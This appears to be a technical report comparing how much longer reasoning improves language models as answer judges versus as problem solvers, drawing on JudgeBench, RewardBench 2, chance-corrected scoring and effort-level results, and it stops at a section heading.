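# Whether longer thinking improves AI judges as much as it improves AI problem solvers

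## Judges, solvers and how the return to thinking is measured

Large language models write text in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Since OpenAI introduced its o1 models in 2024, developers have trained many language models to write out their reasoning before answering, which often improves their answers to hard problems. People also use language models to evaluate answers. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) describes models that rank other models, supply the reward signal in training, or pick the best of several candidate answers. This report asks whether longer reasoning helps a model evaluate answers as much as it helps the model find them. The comparison takes some care because the two tasks are scored on different scales and "more thinking" can mean several things.

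A *solver* is a language model that produces an answer to a problem. A *judge* is a language model that decides which of several answers is best, or whether one answer is correct. A judge of correctness is also called a *verifier*. In *reference-based judging*, the judge sees a correct answer or solution alongside the one it is assessing, so much of its work becomes comparison. Reward models also assess answers, but they typically output a number for each one and write no reasoning, so most of them have no thinking to lengthen. They are relevant here mainly because researchers built some of the benchmarks for them.

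*Thinking tokens* are the units of text a model writes as reasoning before its final answer or verdict. The *thinking budget* is the amount of reasoning the experimenter allows or requests. The *return to thinking* is the change in accuracy when the budget rises while the model and task stay fixed. *Saturation* is the point beyond which a larger budget no longer measurably raises accuracy. *Overthinking* is a fall in accuracy when a model reasons for longer.

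### Setting the budget

The crudest way to control how long a model thinks is to turn thinking on or off, which many open models allow. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) compares the two modes in judges from Alibaba's Qwen3 family with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. It measures the judge's accuracy with reasoning minus its accuracy without, and the ratio of tokens used in the two modes. This gives one accuracy difference per model and task, but doesn't show how accuracy changes at intermediate amounts of thinking.

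"No thinking" can refer to two different settings. *S1Arena-MM* (2026), which tests models that take images and video as well as text, includes both a thinking-off setting and a budget of zero, where the thinking prompt is followed by an empty thought. Neither setting produces thinking tokens, but the models whose prompt changes with the mode, including Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4, were 2.0 to 6.4 points less accurate at budget zero than with thinking off. Measuring the gain from thinking against budget zero would therefore count those points as part of the gain.

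A token limit gives finer control over how long a model thinks. The experimenter lets the model reason, cuts it off after N tokens and asks for the answer. In *S1Arena-MM* the model does not see its limit, so changing the limit changes only where the same reasoning stops. *LLM-as-Jev* (2026) applies a token limit to a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, that chooses among candidate answers. Reasoning for up to 256 tokens brought no significant gain, because the model used its first tokens to restate the task. Above 512 tokens, accuracy rose with the limit, up to 4,096. A model that planned for 256 tokens might do better with them than one that is cut off partway through a longer line of reasoning.

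Commercial models often offer an effort level instead, such as low, medium or high. Tan and colleagues ran OpenAI's o3-mini as a judge at three levels, and its accuracy rose with each. An effort level does not fix the number of tokens a model uses. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote about 2,400 reasoning tokens at its default setting and about 10,400 at high, while Claude Opus 4.7 accepted no manual budget. Levels are even harder to compare across providers. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) uses Gemini's documentation to match OpenAI's "low" with a Gemini budget of 1,024 tokens, but that budget is a maximum, and two models with equivalent maximums can use quite different numbers of tokens.

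Forced continuation makes a model reason for longer than it otherwise would. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) block the marker that would end the model's reasoning and append "Wait", so the model continues and sometimes corrects itself. The full technique raised their solver's accuracy from 50% to 57% on AIME24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. The gains levelled off by the sixth "Wait", and blocking the end marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops.

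Muennighoff and colleagues also put numbers on the quality of a control method. One is the share of runs whose token count stays within the prescribed bounds. Another is the average slope of accuracy against thinking tokens, taken over all pairs of budgets:

$$\text{Scaling} = \frac{1}{\binom{|\mathcal{A}|}{2}} \sum_{b > a} \frac{f(b) - f(a)}{b - a}$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of runs at different budgets, $a$ and $b$ are token counts, and $f$ is the accuracy reached at each count. This average slope is about the closest thing in the literature to a single figure for the return to thinking. But it can hide saturation, because a curve that rises early and then flattens can have the same average slope as one that climbs slowly throughout.

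All of these methods lengthen or shorten one line of reasoning, in which later tokens can build on earlier ones. *Repeated judging* instead collects several independent verdicts or scores on the same answer and combines them. The equivalent for solvers is majority voting over many sampled answers. A related measure, *pass@N*, is the probability that at least one of N sampled answers is correct.

Eight short verdicts and one verdict eight times as long may use the same amount of compute, but they test different things. The difference matters because judges are noisy. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judges changed their verdict on an identical pair about 14% of the time when asked again. Combining verdicts can average out that noise, but it cannot remove a *systematic error*, one the judge tends to repeat. A longer chain of reasoning might at least reach the step where the mistake occurs.

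### JudgeBench

JudgeBench uses existing questions that have known answers and a way to check them. The knowledge questions come from MMLU-Pro, a set of college-level multiple-choice questions with up to ten options. The reasoning puzzles and competition mathematics come from LiveBench, and the programming-contest problems come from LiveCodeBench. Tan and colleagues sampled several answers to each question from GPT-4o, graded them, and dropped every question on which the answers were all correct or all incorrect. They then paired one correct answer with one incorrect answer for each remaining question. This selection ties the difficulty of judging a pair to the difficulty of solving the question.

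Of 1,400 MMLU-Pro questions, 347 produced at least one correct and one incorrect answer. From these, Tan and colleagues drew 11 pairs in each of 14 disciplines, which gave 154 knowledge pairs. The finished set also has 98 pairs in reasoning, 56 in mathematics and 42 in coding, for a total of 350.

Automatic graders sometimes fail a correct answer for its formatting, so Tan and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini grade the answers and dropped any on which it disagreed with the automatic check. The same model wrote both answers in each pair, so a judge can infer little from style. For example, correct answers average 562 tokens and incorrect ones 561. But this design biases the test against the model that wrote the answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3% on the GPT-4o pairs but 44.8% on a second set of 270 pairs that it had written itself.

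Each judge sees each pair of answers twice, with the order swapped the second time. The verdict counts as right if the judge prefers the correct answer both times, or prefers it once and calls a tie once. A judge that contradicts itself or calls two ties gets no credit. This rule heavily penalizes indecision. For example, PandaLM, an older model fine-tuned for judging, declared a tie in 479 of its 700 judgments and scored 13%.

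### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of tasks, with 1,865 prompts in six domains. In five of them, the judge sees four answers and must pick the only correct one.

- Factuality (475 prompts) sets an accurate answer against three with factual errors.
- Precise instruction following (160) attaches a checkable constraint to the prompt, such as avoiding the letter "u", which only one of the four answers obeys.
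- Mathematics (183) has one correct and three incorrect solutions to questions that people really asked.
- Safety (450) sets an answer that declines a harmful request against three that comply.
- Focus (495) sets an answer to the question against three answers to slightly altered versions of it.

The sixth domain, Ties (102 prompts), needs its own scoring method because its questions have many right answers, as in "Name a color of the rainbow". The score reflects both whether every correct answer is rated above every incorrect one and whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers exceeds the spread among the correct ones. A judge that only picks a winner gives no ratings to score, so studies of judges tend to drop the domain. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) drops it, leaving 1,763 prompts, and *CLM-as-a-Judge* (Nandakishore, 2026) also drops it, so their averages are not directly comparable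 with the official ones.

The official score is the plain average of the six domain scores, regardless of how many prompts each domain has, so one instruction-following prompt weighs about three times as much as one focus prompt. Malik and colleagues also tried two ways of prompting each generative judge, either to choose the best of the four answers or to rate each answer separately from 1 to 10, with partial credit when the right answer shares the top rating. They report whichever worked better. This favors the judges and makes a return to thinking harder to measure, since the better prompt could change with the thinking budget.

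The accuracy of the labels also limits what can be measured. In the factuality domain, the labels are based on agreement between two language models, with spot checks by the researchers, so any mistake the two models share ends up in the answer key. If a judge's score stops rising in this domain, the cause may be the judge's limited ability or errors in the labels.

### Why percentage points mislead

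If a judge's accuracy rises from 60% to 70% when choosing between two answers, and a solver's rises from 20% to 40% on open-ended questions, the solver has gained twice as many percentage points. But random guessing would score 50% on the judge's task and almost nothing on the solver's.

Suppose the judge identifies the better answer for a share $k$ of the pairs and guesses on the rest. Its accuracy is then $k + (1-k) \times \text{chance}$. Solving for $k$ gives the chance-corrected measure:

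$$k = \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}}$$

| Task | Chance | Accuracy, small budget | Accuracy, large budget | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, choice of two | 50% | 60% | 70% | 0.2 → 0.4 |
| Judge, choice of four | 25% | 40% | 55% | 0.2 → 0.4 |
| Solver, open answer | about 0% | 20% | 40% | 0.2 → 0.4 |

Gains of 10, 15 and 20 points are equal on this measure. The formula has the same form as Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. *JudgeProfile* (2026) uses kappa to compare judges with one another.

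The formula treats a judge as either knowing the answer or guessing blindly, which is too simple because judges often have partial evidence. A judge and a solver that both score 0.4 therefore need not be equally able. A useful cross-check is the share of errors that the larger budget removes. The judge's errors fall from 40% to 30% and the solver's from 80% to 60%, a quarter in both cases. The chance level cancels out of this ratio, provided it is the same at both budgets, so the comparison is useful when the chance level is unclear.

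It is unclear what score a guessing judge would get on JudgeBench. This kind of scoring is usually called *consistent accuracy*, the share of answer pairs judged correctly when the judge sees each pair in both orders. The formal definition in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) requires the right verdict in both orders, while JudgeBench also accepts one right verdict and one tie. Tan and colleagues compare their judges with a guessing baseline of 50%, which is correct when a judge sees each pair only once. A judge that guesses independently in each order is right both times with probability ½ × ½, or 25%. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) applies the same arithmetic to more trials. On a question with five options, a random guesser is right in all ten of ten independent trials about once in ten million.

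Ties also change the chance baseline. *mimeo* (2026) points out that the chance level of agreement between the two orders depends on how often a judge uses wins, losses and ties. The same applies to scores under JudgeBench's rule. A judge that guesses independently in each order and favors neither answer can expect to score at most one third, which it reaches by picking each answer a third of the time and calling a tie otherwise.

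A judge can ignore correctness without guessing independently. One that always picks the answer shown first gets 50% on plain accuracy when both orders appear, as *JudgeSense* (2026) notes, but 0% on consistent accuracy. One that always picks the longer answer never contradicts itself, so its consistent accuracy would be around 50% on JudgeBench, where length is uninformative. A consistent accuracy of 50% can therefore mean either no ability to judge correctness or performance a third of the way from independent guessing to perfection.

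Behind this lies a simple identity. Leave ties aside, let $a$ be plain accuracy averaged over the two orders, and let $d$ be the share of pairs on which the verdict flips when the order does. Each flipped pair contributes exactly one right verdict out of two, so

$$\text{consistent accuracy} = a - \frac{d}{2}$$

A judge with a plain accuracy of 70% that flips on 40% of pairs would have a consistent accuracy of 50%. If a larger thinking budget cut the flips to 20% without changing plain accuracy, consistent accuracy would rise to 60%. Thinking would appear to improve the judge by ten points, even though the judge would be no more likely to judge a pair correctly in a single showing.

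Flip rates are large enough for this to matter. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured them on 1,120 pairs of answers and found rates of 25% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, 44% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 76% for Llama3-8B-Instruct. On JudgeBench, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork judge scored 53.4% and contradicted itself on 18.9% of pairs. Because it never called a tie, these figures give a plain accuracy of 62.9%.

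Steadier verdicts are useful, and a user who needs reliable rankings may value them as much as accuracy. But steadiness is a different benefit from better discrimination, and a solver's score has no equivalent to it. Studies also report different quantities. Nandakishore scores JudgeBench by plain accuracy, with chance at 50%, so his 61.1% for Qwen3-8B cannot be compared directly with the figures in Tan and colleagues' tables.

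### What a fair comparison needs

To compare what judges and solvers gain from longer thinking, the judge and the solver have to be the same model. On the proof-grading task in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, raising reasoning effort from minimal to the highest setting increased the agreement of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, from 0.72 to 0.84. On a separate sample of 200 proofs, Gemini 3.1 Pro's agreement stayed at 0.840 while its reasoning grew roughly fourfold. If the judge and the solver came from different model families, a gap like this could be mistaken for a difference between judging and solving.

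Judges and solvers also have to be tested on the same underlying problems. Tan and colleagues did this well by having four models solve the questions whose answers those models had judged. But they ran each model at a single setting, so their results compare accuracy at judging and solving without measuring how much either improves with longer thinking.

Measuring the return to thinking requires testing several token budgets while holding everything else constant. The test in *LLM-as-Jev* would have found no return if it had stopped at 256 tokens. *SLMJury* (2026) compares reference-based judges at limits of 10 and 8,192 tokens, but the two conditions differ in more than length. The prompt in the short condition also tells the judge to look only at the final answer, and models with native thinking switch from deterministic to random sampling in the long condition. The difference in results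 therefore mixes the effect of length with the effects of prompt and sampling. In addition, models that always think use up the 10-token limit before they reach a verdict.

Missing verdicts need to be counted separately because they look like failures of judgment in the final score. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) averages a judge's probabilities over both orders of each pair. One Qwen judge in that paper lost 67 pairs it had got right in the original order because it produced no valid output in the swapped order.

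The comparison should also use the number of tokens the model actually wrote, including any reasoning in the visible reply, because token limits only cap that number and effort labels only suggest it. To compare models, Tan and colleagues had each judge write its own answer to the question first, with room for 4,096 tokens, so even a model with no thinking mode reasoned at some length. GPT-4o scored 56.6% with that prompt and 50.9% when asked only for a verdict. Extra thinking has less to add to a baseline that already includes a worked solution.

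The results also need confidence intervals. At an accuracy near 70%, 350 pairs give a 95% interval of about 5 points either way, and the 42 coding pairs give about 14. The gain from 50% to 57% in *s1* is two problems out of thirty. Because the same items appear at every budget, the right analysis is paired and looks at the verdicts that changed. If a larger budget corrects 30 of 350 verdicts and makes 10 others wrong, the net gain is 5.7 points. Treating the two runs as separate samples gives an interval of roughly −1 to 12 points, while pairing them gives roughly 2 to 9, which excludes zero. Computing the paired interval requires the verdict on each item.

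## The view that judging gains from thinking as solving does

The main argument for this view is that judging often requires solving. Suppose a judge sees two answers to a competition mathematics problem, 42 and 45, each with a page of fluent algebra. The writing does little to show which is correct, so the judge has to check the algebra or solve the problem. Either task takes the same kind of step-by-step reasoning as solving, so if more tokens make that reasoning more reliable, they should make the judge more accurate too.

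Suppose a judge picks the right answer whenever it can solve the question and guesses otherwise. The share $k$ in the chance correction is then the share of questions it can solve, so a larger thinking budget should remove the same fraction of errors in judging as in solving. The match is only approximate for consistent accuracy, because a judge may solve the question when it sees the pair in one order and fail in the other.

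A judge would gain less than this if it sometimes solved the problem and still picked the wrong answer, perhaps because it favors whichever answer comes first. Better solving would not fix those errors. A judge could gain more if the extra tokens let it compare the two answers line by line and find where they diverge.

### Judges and solvers on the same questions

JudgeBench relies on a version of this argument, assuming that a model that can't reliably answer a question will also struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Tan and colleagues had four models both solve the questions and judge the pairs of answers, and each model's two scores were close. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the questions and judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly. The figures were 64.6% and 64.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 57.7% and 56.9% for Llama 3.1 405B, and 40.3% and 47.1% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

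The match rests on only four models and is much looser within each domain. All four were better at solving the coding problems than at judging answers to them, by 14 to 38 points, but they were better at judging in mathematics. So solving ability can't be the only thing that determines how well a model judges, even if it accounts for much of the overall ranking.

Changing the prompt gives more direct evidence. Tan and colleagues report that when GPT-4o was prompted to write its own answer before judging, its score rose from 44.2% to 50.6% on knowledge pairs, from 48.0% to 54.1% on reasoning and from 66.1% to 75.0% on mathematics, but fell by one pair on coding. This is roughly what one would expect if judging requires solving, but the longer prompt also included an instruction to analyze both answers, which may account for some of the gain.

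### One judge at three effort levels

The best evidence that more thinking improves judging on JudgeBench comes from o3-mini, which OpenAI (2025) released with low, medium and high settings for reasoning effort. Its score as a judge rose from 70.57% at low effort to 76.57% at medium and 80.86% at high. It wrote its own answer before judging at every setting, so these gains are in addition to the benefit of answering first.

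| JudgeBench domain | Pairs | Low | Medium | High | Errors, low → high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 154 | 63.0% | 62.3% | 67.5% | 57 → 50 |
| Reasoning | 98 | 69.4% | 86.7% | 89.8% | 30 → 10 |
| Mathematics | 56 | 83.9% | 85.7% | 87.5% | 9 → 7 |
| Coding | 42 | 83.3% | 92.9% | 100% | 7 → 0 |
| All | 350 | 70.6% | 76.6% | 80.9% | 103 → 67 |

o3-mini made 35% fewer errors at high effort than at low effort. Treating the two runs as separate samples gives a 95% interval of about 15% to 50% for this reduction, so the gain is real but its size is uncertain. Errors fell by 20% from low to medium effort, and by 18% of the remainder from medium to high. The return looks steady, although neither step can be distinguished from zero on its own without the verdicts on individual pairs. Some of the improvement may also come from more consistent verdicts rather than better discrimination.

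More than half of the net improvement comes from the reasoning puzzles, where errors fell from 30 to 10. In these puzzles, the model has all the facts and needs to work through many steps. Knowledge questions often depend on a fact the model either has or lacks, and o3-mini did no better on them at medium effort than at low. It made only nine errors on the mathematics pairs at low effort, which left little room for improvement.

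One can check whether o3-mini gains as much when it solves problems by computing the same cut in errors from OpenAI's published solving scores. The company's *simple evals* repository lists scores for seven tests at all three levels.

| Test | Low | Medium | High | Errors removed, low to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (short programs) | 94.5 | 96.3 | 97.6 | 56% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 95.8 | 97.3 | 97.9 | 50% |
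| **JudgeBench (judging)** | **70.6** | **76.6** | **80.9** | **35%** |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 67.6 | 74.9 | 77.2 | 30% |
| MGSM (school mathematics in several languages) | 89.4 | 90.8 | 92.0 | 25% |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 77.6 | 79.2 | 80.6 | 13% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 84.9 | 85.9 | 86.9 | 13% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 13.0 | 13.4 | 13.8 | 1% |

The result depends almost entirely on which solving test one picks. Judging gains nearly three times as much from thinking as solving does on MMLU, about the same as solving on GPQA, and less than solving on MATH. Several of the solving figures are also fragile. The MATH score comes from a 500-problem version, so the 50% cut amounts to about ten problems, and OpenAI regards MGSM and DROP as saturated for its newer models.

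Comparisons of judging and solving within the same subject rest on small counts, though they might seem fairer. JudgeBench's knowledge pairs come from MMLU-Pro, a harder descendant of MMLU. With longer thinking, o3-mini made 12% fewer errors on those pairs and 13% fewer on MMLU. The judging figure reflects a difference of seven errors, and its interval runs from a 35% fall in errors to a 19% rise, so the close match may well be luck. In mathematics, errors fell by 22% in judging and 50% in solving, again on a handful of items.

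Other models' gains in solving also vary this way from test to test. At high effort, OpenAI's o4-mini made 53% fewer errors on MATH than at low effort and 29% fewer on GPQA, but its SimpleQA score fell from 20.2 to 19.3. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports an even wider range for the larger of OpenAI's two open models. Going from low to high effort removed 90% of its errors on AIME 2024, 40% on GPQA and only 10% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. The same model also improved as a judge of proofs in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, where it disagreed with the reference grades 43% less often, a gain within its range for solving.

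So longer thinking doesn't help solvers by one fixed amount that judges could be expected to match. The simple model predicts that it cuts solving and judging errors equally on the same questions, but none of these comparisons uses the same questions for both. A cheap, direct test would be to have o3-mini solve the questions behind the 350 pairs at each effort level, then compare the drop in solving errors with the drop in judging errors.

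### Effort series on newer models

There doesn't seem to be a comparable JudgeBench series for a newer model. Recent results usually give one setting for each model, and comparing different models is poor evidence about thinking. For example, *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports RewardBench 2 scores of 88.5% for Claude Opus with thinking and 82.7% for GPT-5.6 without reasoning, both on a sample of 300 items. The gap could come from the thinking or from other differences between the models. The same paper reports 87.5% on the full set for d1-ultra, a judge that writes no reasoning, so a high score doesn't require a long chain of thought.

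More effort also improved judging in *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), where language models judge agents that carry out tasks on a computer. GPT-5.6 Sol's average over four parts of the assessment rose from 78.4 at low effort to 80.1 at medium and 81.5 at high. The rise from low to high closed about 14% of the gap to a perfect score. Sol wrote about 2,700 tokens at low effort and 4,900 at high, but it read about 145,000 tokens of input, so the extra reasoning raised the total cost by only about 7%. Raising a smaller model's effort was often better value than using a larger model. GPT-5.6 Terra at maximum effort slightly outperformed Sol at medium and cost 22% less.

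However, the gains in *OSWorld-Pro* were uneven. With more effort, the models generally got worse at judging whether a subgoal was feasible, because they came to overestimate feasibility. Some models also did better with no reasoning than with a little.

*LLM-as-a-Judge for Scalable Test Coverage Evaluation* (2025) has models score how well software tests cover what they are supposed to. The average error in GPT-5's scores fell from 7.7 points at low effort to 6.6 at medium and 6.2 at high, a cut of 20%, while the cost per thousand evaluations rose from about $24 to $79. But the error of GPT-5 Nano, the smallest model in the family, grew from 9.7 points at low effort to 17.0 at high. The argument from solving can explain a small gain, or none where the task involves little to solve, but not an increase in error this large.

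### Thinking on and off in small judges

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives a more detailed comparison for small open models, though only between thinking and not thinking. It tests Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on RewardBench, the 2024 predecessor of RewardBench 2, in which each item pairs a better answer with a worse one. The Chat category covers ordinary requests, Chat Hard has pairs in which the worse answer is easily mistaken for the better one, Safety tests judgments of when a model should refuse, and Reasoning contains mathematics and code. The judges compared every pair in both orders, and the scores below are plain accuracy averaged over the two, with chance at 50%.

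| Model | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, off → on | 64.0 → 83.0 | 44.5 → 46.6 | 47.8 → 48.1 | 51.5 → 70.3 | 51.9 → 62.0 |
| 1.7B, off → on | 86.5 → 93.0 | 46.6 → 60.1 | 71.6 → 71.7 | 65.8 → 86.9 | 67.6 → 77.9 |
| 4B, off → on | 95.1 → 96.1 | 60.1 → 78.8 | 84.2 → 87.7 | 77.1 → 96.1 | 79.1 → 89.7 |

Thinking raised average accuracy by about 10 points for judges of every size. The share of errors it removed grew with the judge's size, from 21% for the smallest to 32% for the middle one and 51% for the largest. Because these are plain accuracies, steadier verdicts alone can't explain the gain.

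The largest and most consistent gains were in Reasoning, at around 20 points for each model. Jayarao and colleagues also compared verdicts with and without thinking item by item. In Reasoning, the judge was right only with thinking on 16.6% of items and right only without it on 1.7%. In Chat the figures were 2.7% and 1.8%, so thinking corrected only slightly more verdicts than it made wrong. This fits the argument that thinking helps a judge when there is something to solve.

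The smallest model scored below 50% on Chat Hard and Safety even with thinking, so extra tokens couldn't make up for the ability it lacked. It also failed to give a verdict in the required format on 13.9% of Reasoning items with thinking on, against 7.5% with it off. Its gain in that category might have been larger if it had always given a usable verdict.

#### What the thinking cost

Jayarao and colleagues put the extra computation at under twice the baseline. Their estimates average 1.8 times across the four categories for the two larger models and 2.2 times for the smallest. These ratios are low because they include the computation used to read the question and both answers, which thinking doesn't change. For the 4B model, the computation used for writing rose about 3.6-fold in Safety and 7.3-fold in Reasoning. A user who pays more for output tokens than for input tokens would see their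 bill rise by more than the overall ratio.

By the same estimates, output made up about a fifth of the judges' computation with thinking off, so they wrote more than a bare verdict. The experiment therefore compares a short written judgment with a longer one, which resembles a change in thinking budget more than the on/off label suggests.

The 4B judge's main alternatives to thinking all gave smaller gains:

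| Method | Gain in average accuracy | Computation relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | 10.5 points | 1.8× |
| Reference answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.2 points | 1.4× |
| Written rubric | 4.9 points | 1.3× |
| Seven worked examples in the prompt | 4.5 points | 8.2× |
| Repeated judging, verdicts combined | 0.9 points | 3.0× |

The examples used a lot of compute because the judge had to read all seven every time. The figure for reference answers excludes the compute Claude used to write them.

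In Reasoning, giving the 4B judge a reference solution raised its score from 77.1% to 85.7%, less than half of the gain from thinking. This is some evidence against the view that thinking helps mainly by letting the judge solve the problem, since a solution should then provide most of the benefit. The gain may have been smaller because some of Claude's references were wrong, or because a judge without much room to reason can't make full use of a solution. It still has to work out whether a differently written answer agrees with the reference.

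Rubrics beat thinking in Safety. The 4B judge scored 95.3% with a rubric and 87.7% with thinking, and the 1.7B judge scored 84.5% and 71.7%. Jayarao and colleagues attribute this to the task, which is to apply a policy. A judge that doesn't know what counts as a good refusal can't work out the policy by thinking longer, but it can read the policy in a rubric. The smallest model could not use the rubric and scored 44.0% with it, below its baseline. They did not report results for thinking and a rubric together, which might have been the strongest combination.

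#### Resistance to irrelevant cues

A judge can solve a problem correctly and still misjudge the answers, for example because of bias. Such errors are the main way a judge could gain less from thinking than a solver does, so it matters whether thinking also reduces bias. Jayarao and colleagues tested this with the 4B model on a sample of 1,000 items. They swapped the order of the answers, or added a sentence claiming that 90% of people preferred one of them, that a well-known system had written it, or that its author belonged to a particular demographic group. They also tested adding an irrelevant remark about volunteering at an animal shelter, and having a second model pad the worse answer.

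Averaged over all six tests, the judge's consistency rose from about 85% without thinking to 91% with it. It rose from 83.4% to 91.3% when the order of the answers was swapped, and from 73.9% to 83.5% when answers were padded, though padding still caused many failures. The improvement was smallest for claims about who had written the answer, from 91.2% to 93.2%. On the Chat Hard items in that test, consistency fell slightly with thinking, from 85.7% to 83.7%.

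The gains also held in other languages. On a 20% sample of M-RewardBench, a multilingual version of the test, thinking raised the 4B judge's average from 75.6% to 84.5% and improved its score in all 23 languages. Again, Reasoning improved most, by 20 points, and Chat did not improve.

#### How far the results extend

These results show that some thinking is better than little thinking for small judges on RewardBench. They don't show whether judges keep improving at higher thinking budgets or level off. The 4B model already scores 96.1% in Reasoning, so it has almost no room to improve there. Tan and colleagues note that the strongest models reach up to 97% on RewardBench's mathematics and code, and suspect that developers have trained on much of the material. Jayarao and colleagues also didn't have the Qwen3 models solve the problems whose answers they judged, so the 10-point gain in judging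 can't be compared with a gain in solving.

It is also unclear how the benefit changes in larger models. *Reasoning Is Not Free*, which also covers JudgeBench and RewardBench 2, finds that larger judges have less room to improve because they already do better without reasoning. In Jayarao and colleagues' data, however, the gain in points held steady up to 4 billion parameters. Both studies used general-purpose models, unlike *JudgeLRM* (2025), which trains small models specifically to reason as judges.

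## The view that judging levels off early

The second view is that a little reasoning helps most judges a lot, while further reasoning mainly uses more compute. Comparisons of judges with thinking on and off, including the RewardBench 2 results in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, can't test this because they include only one amount of thinking.

A plausible explanation for early levelling is that longer thinking helps only with cases of intermediate difficulty. It doesn't help a judge compare two answers when one contains an obvious mistake, or when the judge lacks a fact or skill that thinking can't supply. A judge may face fewer intermediate cases than a solver does, because one definite error is enough to reject an answer, whereas a solver has to get every step right. The judge's accuracy would then rise quickly and level off.

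### Flat results

The clearest example of longer thinking failing to improve a judge comes from grading proofs. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, the judge reads an Olympiad problem, a reference solution and a candidate proof, then scores the proof on a seven-point scale where 6 or more is a pass. Gemini 3.1 Pro's pass or fail decisions matched the human experts' on 84.0% of 200 proofs at both its default and high thinking settings, although high cost four times as much. The scores themselves don't seem to have improved either, because their rank correlation with the experts' scores fell from 0.714 at default to 0.704 at high.

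In a test on video, a single model's judging improved between minimal and low thinking effort, then leveled off. *PlaylistEval* (Islam and Song, 2026) has judges compare two answers to a question about a collection of videos roughly 100 hours long. The worse answer contains visual errors that a reader of the transcript couldn't detect, and the judge sees 128 frames chosen by a search system, along with the audio around them. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite was right on 51.7% of 630 pairs at minimal effort, barely above guessing. It reached 59.2% at low effort, 59.5% at medium and 59.7% at high. Corrected for chance, its accuracy rose from 0.03 to 0.18 and then to 0.19.

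Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) found much the same in *LifeSearch* when choosing a judge for a benchmark of research reports. Experts had marked 402 requirements in 20 reports as met or unmet, and each candidate judge marked them three times. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 84.25% at low effort and 83.50% at high, so Wang and colleagues adopted the low setting. Switching thinking on helped other models. Gemini 3.5 Flash, for example, rose from 75.6% with thinking off to 82.4% at high effort, though the sampling temperature changed too.

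Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, asked ten models whether 600 answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam were correct, supplying the right answer each time. Averaged over the models and three prompts, accuracy was 96.4% at low reasoning effort and 96.5% at medium, the default. They recommend low effort as one way to keep a judge simple and cheap.

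Some judges do well with no written reasoning. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared Jev, a model that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text, with three inexpensive language models on about 5,000 judgments from seven benchmarks. In 27 comparisons, Jev was significantly more accurate in four and significantly less accurate in four. The broad conclusions held when the language models ran at high effort. Because these are different models, the result can't isolate the effect of thinking, but it suggests that much everyday judging needs little of it.

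The table collects the effort comparisons and adds the full series from *OSWorld-Pro*, where the judge labels each step of an agent's work on a computer. The *OSWorld-Pro* score averages four measures of agreement with human labels, and the costs are for the whole run.

| Judge | Task and sample | Settings | Tokens written per item | Score (%) | Cost (US dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 200 proofs | default → high | 2,400 → 10,400 | 84.0 → 84.0 | 7.07 → 28.61 |
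| GPT-OSS-120B | 200 other proofs | minimal → highest | – | 72 → 84 | – |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 630 pairs about videos | minimal → low → medium → high | 364 → 1,035 → 1,447 → 1,948 | 51.7 → 59.2 → 59.5 → 59.7 | 8.26 → 8.79 → 9.11 → 9.50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 402 report requirements | low → high | – | 84.25 → 83.50 | – |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 402 report requirements | off → low → high | – | 78.6 → 80.1 → 81.4 | – |
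| Ten models, averaged | 600 exam answers | low → default | – | 96.4 → 96.5 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 305 computer tasks | none → low → medium → high → extra high → maximum | 2,069 → 2,706 → 3,631 → 4,900 → 7,072 → 12,004 | 74.8 → 78.4 → 80.1 → 81.5 → 82.0 → 82.0 | 189 → 193 → 199 → 206 → 220 → 250 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 305 computer tasks | same six | 1,961 → 2,609 → 2,925 → 4,168 → 7,192 → 18,266 | 77.2 → 75.6 → 76.2 → 77.1 → 79.3 → 80.9 | 95 → 98 → 99 → 103 → 115 → 155 |
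| GPT-5.6 Luna | 305 computer tasks | same six | 1,932 → 2,309 → 2,942 → 6,713 → 11,736 → 18,111 | 71.0 → 70.6 → 71.3 → 72.9 → 74.5 → 75.7 | 9.5 → 9.7 → 9.9 → 11.3 → 13.1 → 15.5 |

### Results that keep rising

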